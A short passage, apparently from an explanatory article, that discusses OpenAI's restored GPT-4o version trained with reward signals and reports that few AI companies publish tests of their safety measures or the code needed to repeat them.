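The GPT-4o case also partly supports the method, because the version OpenAI restored had been trained with reward signals too, and OpenAI described its answers as more balanced. The April failure came from a particular mixture of signals.

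Outsiders have to rely heavily on developers' word about current models. Of the thirteen companies Wan and colleagues examined, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of the effectiveness of their safety measures, a category that includes training against harmful answers. None released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.
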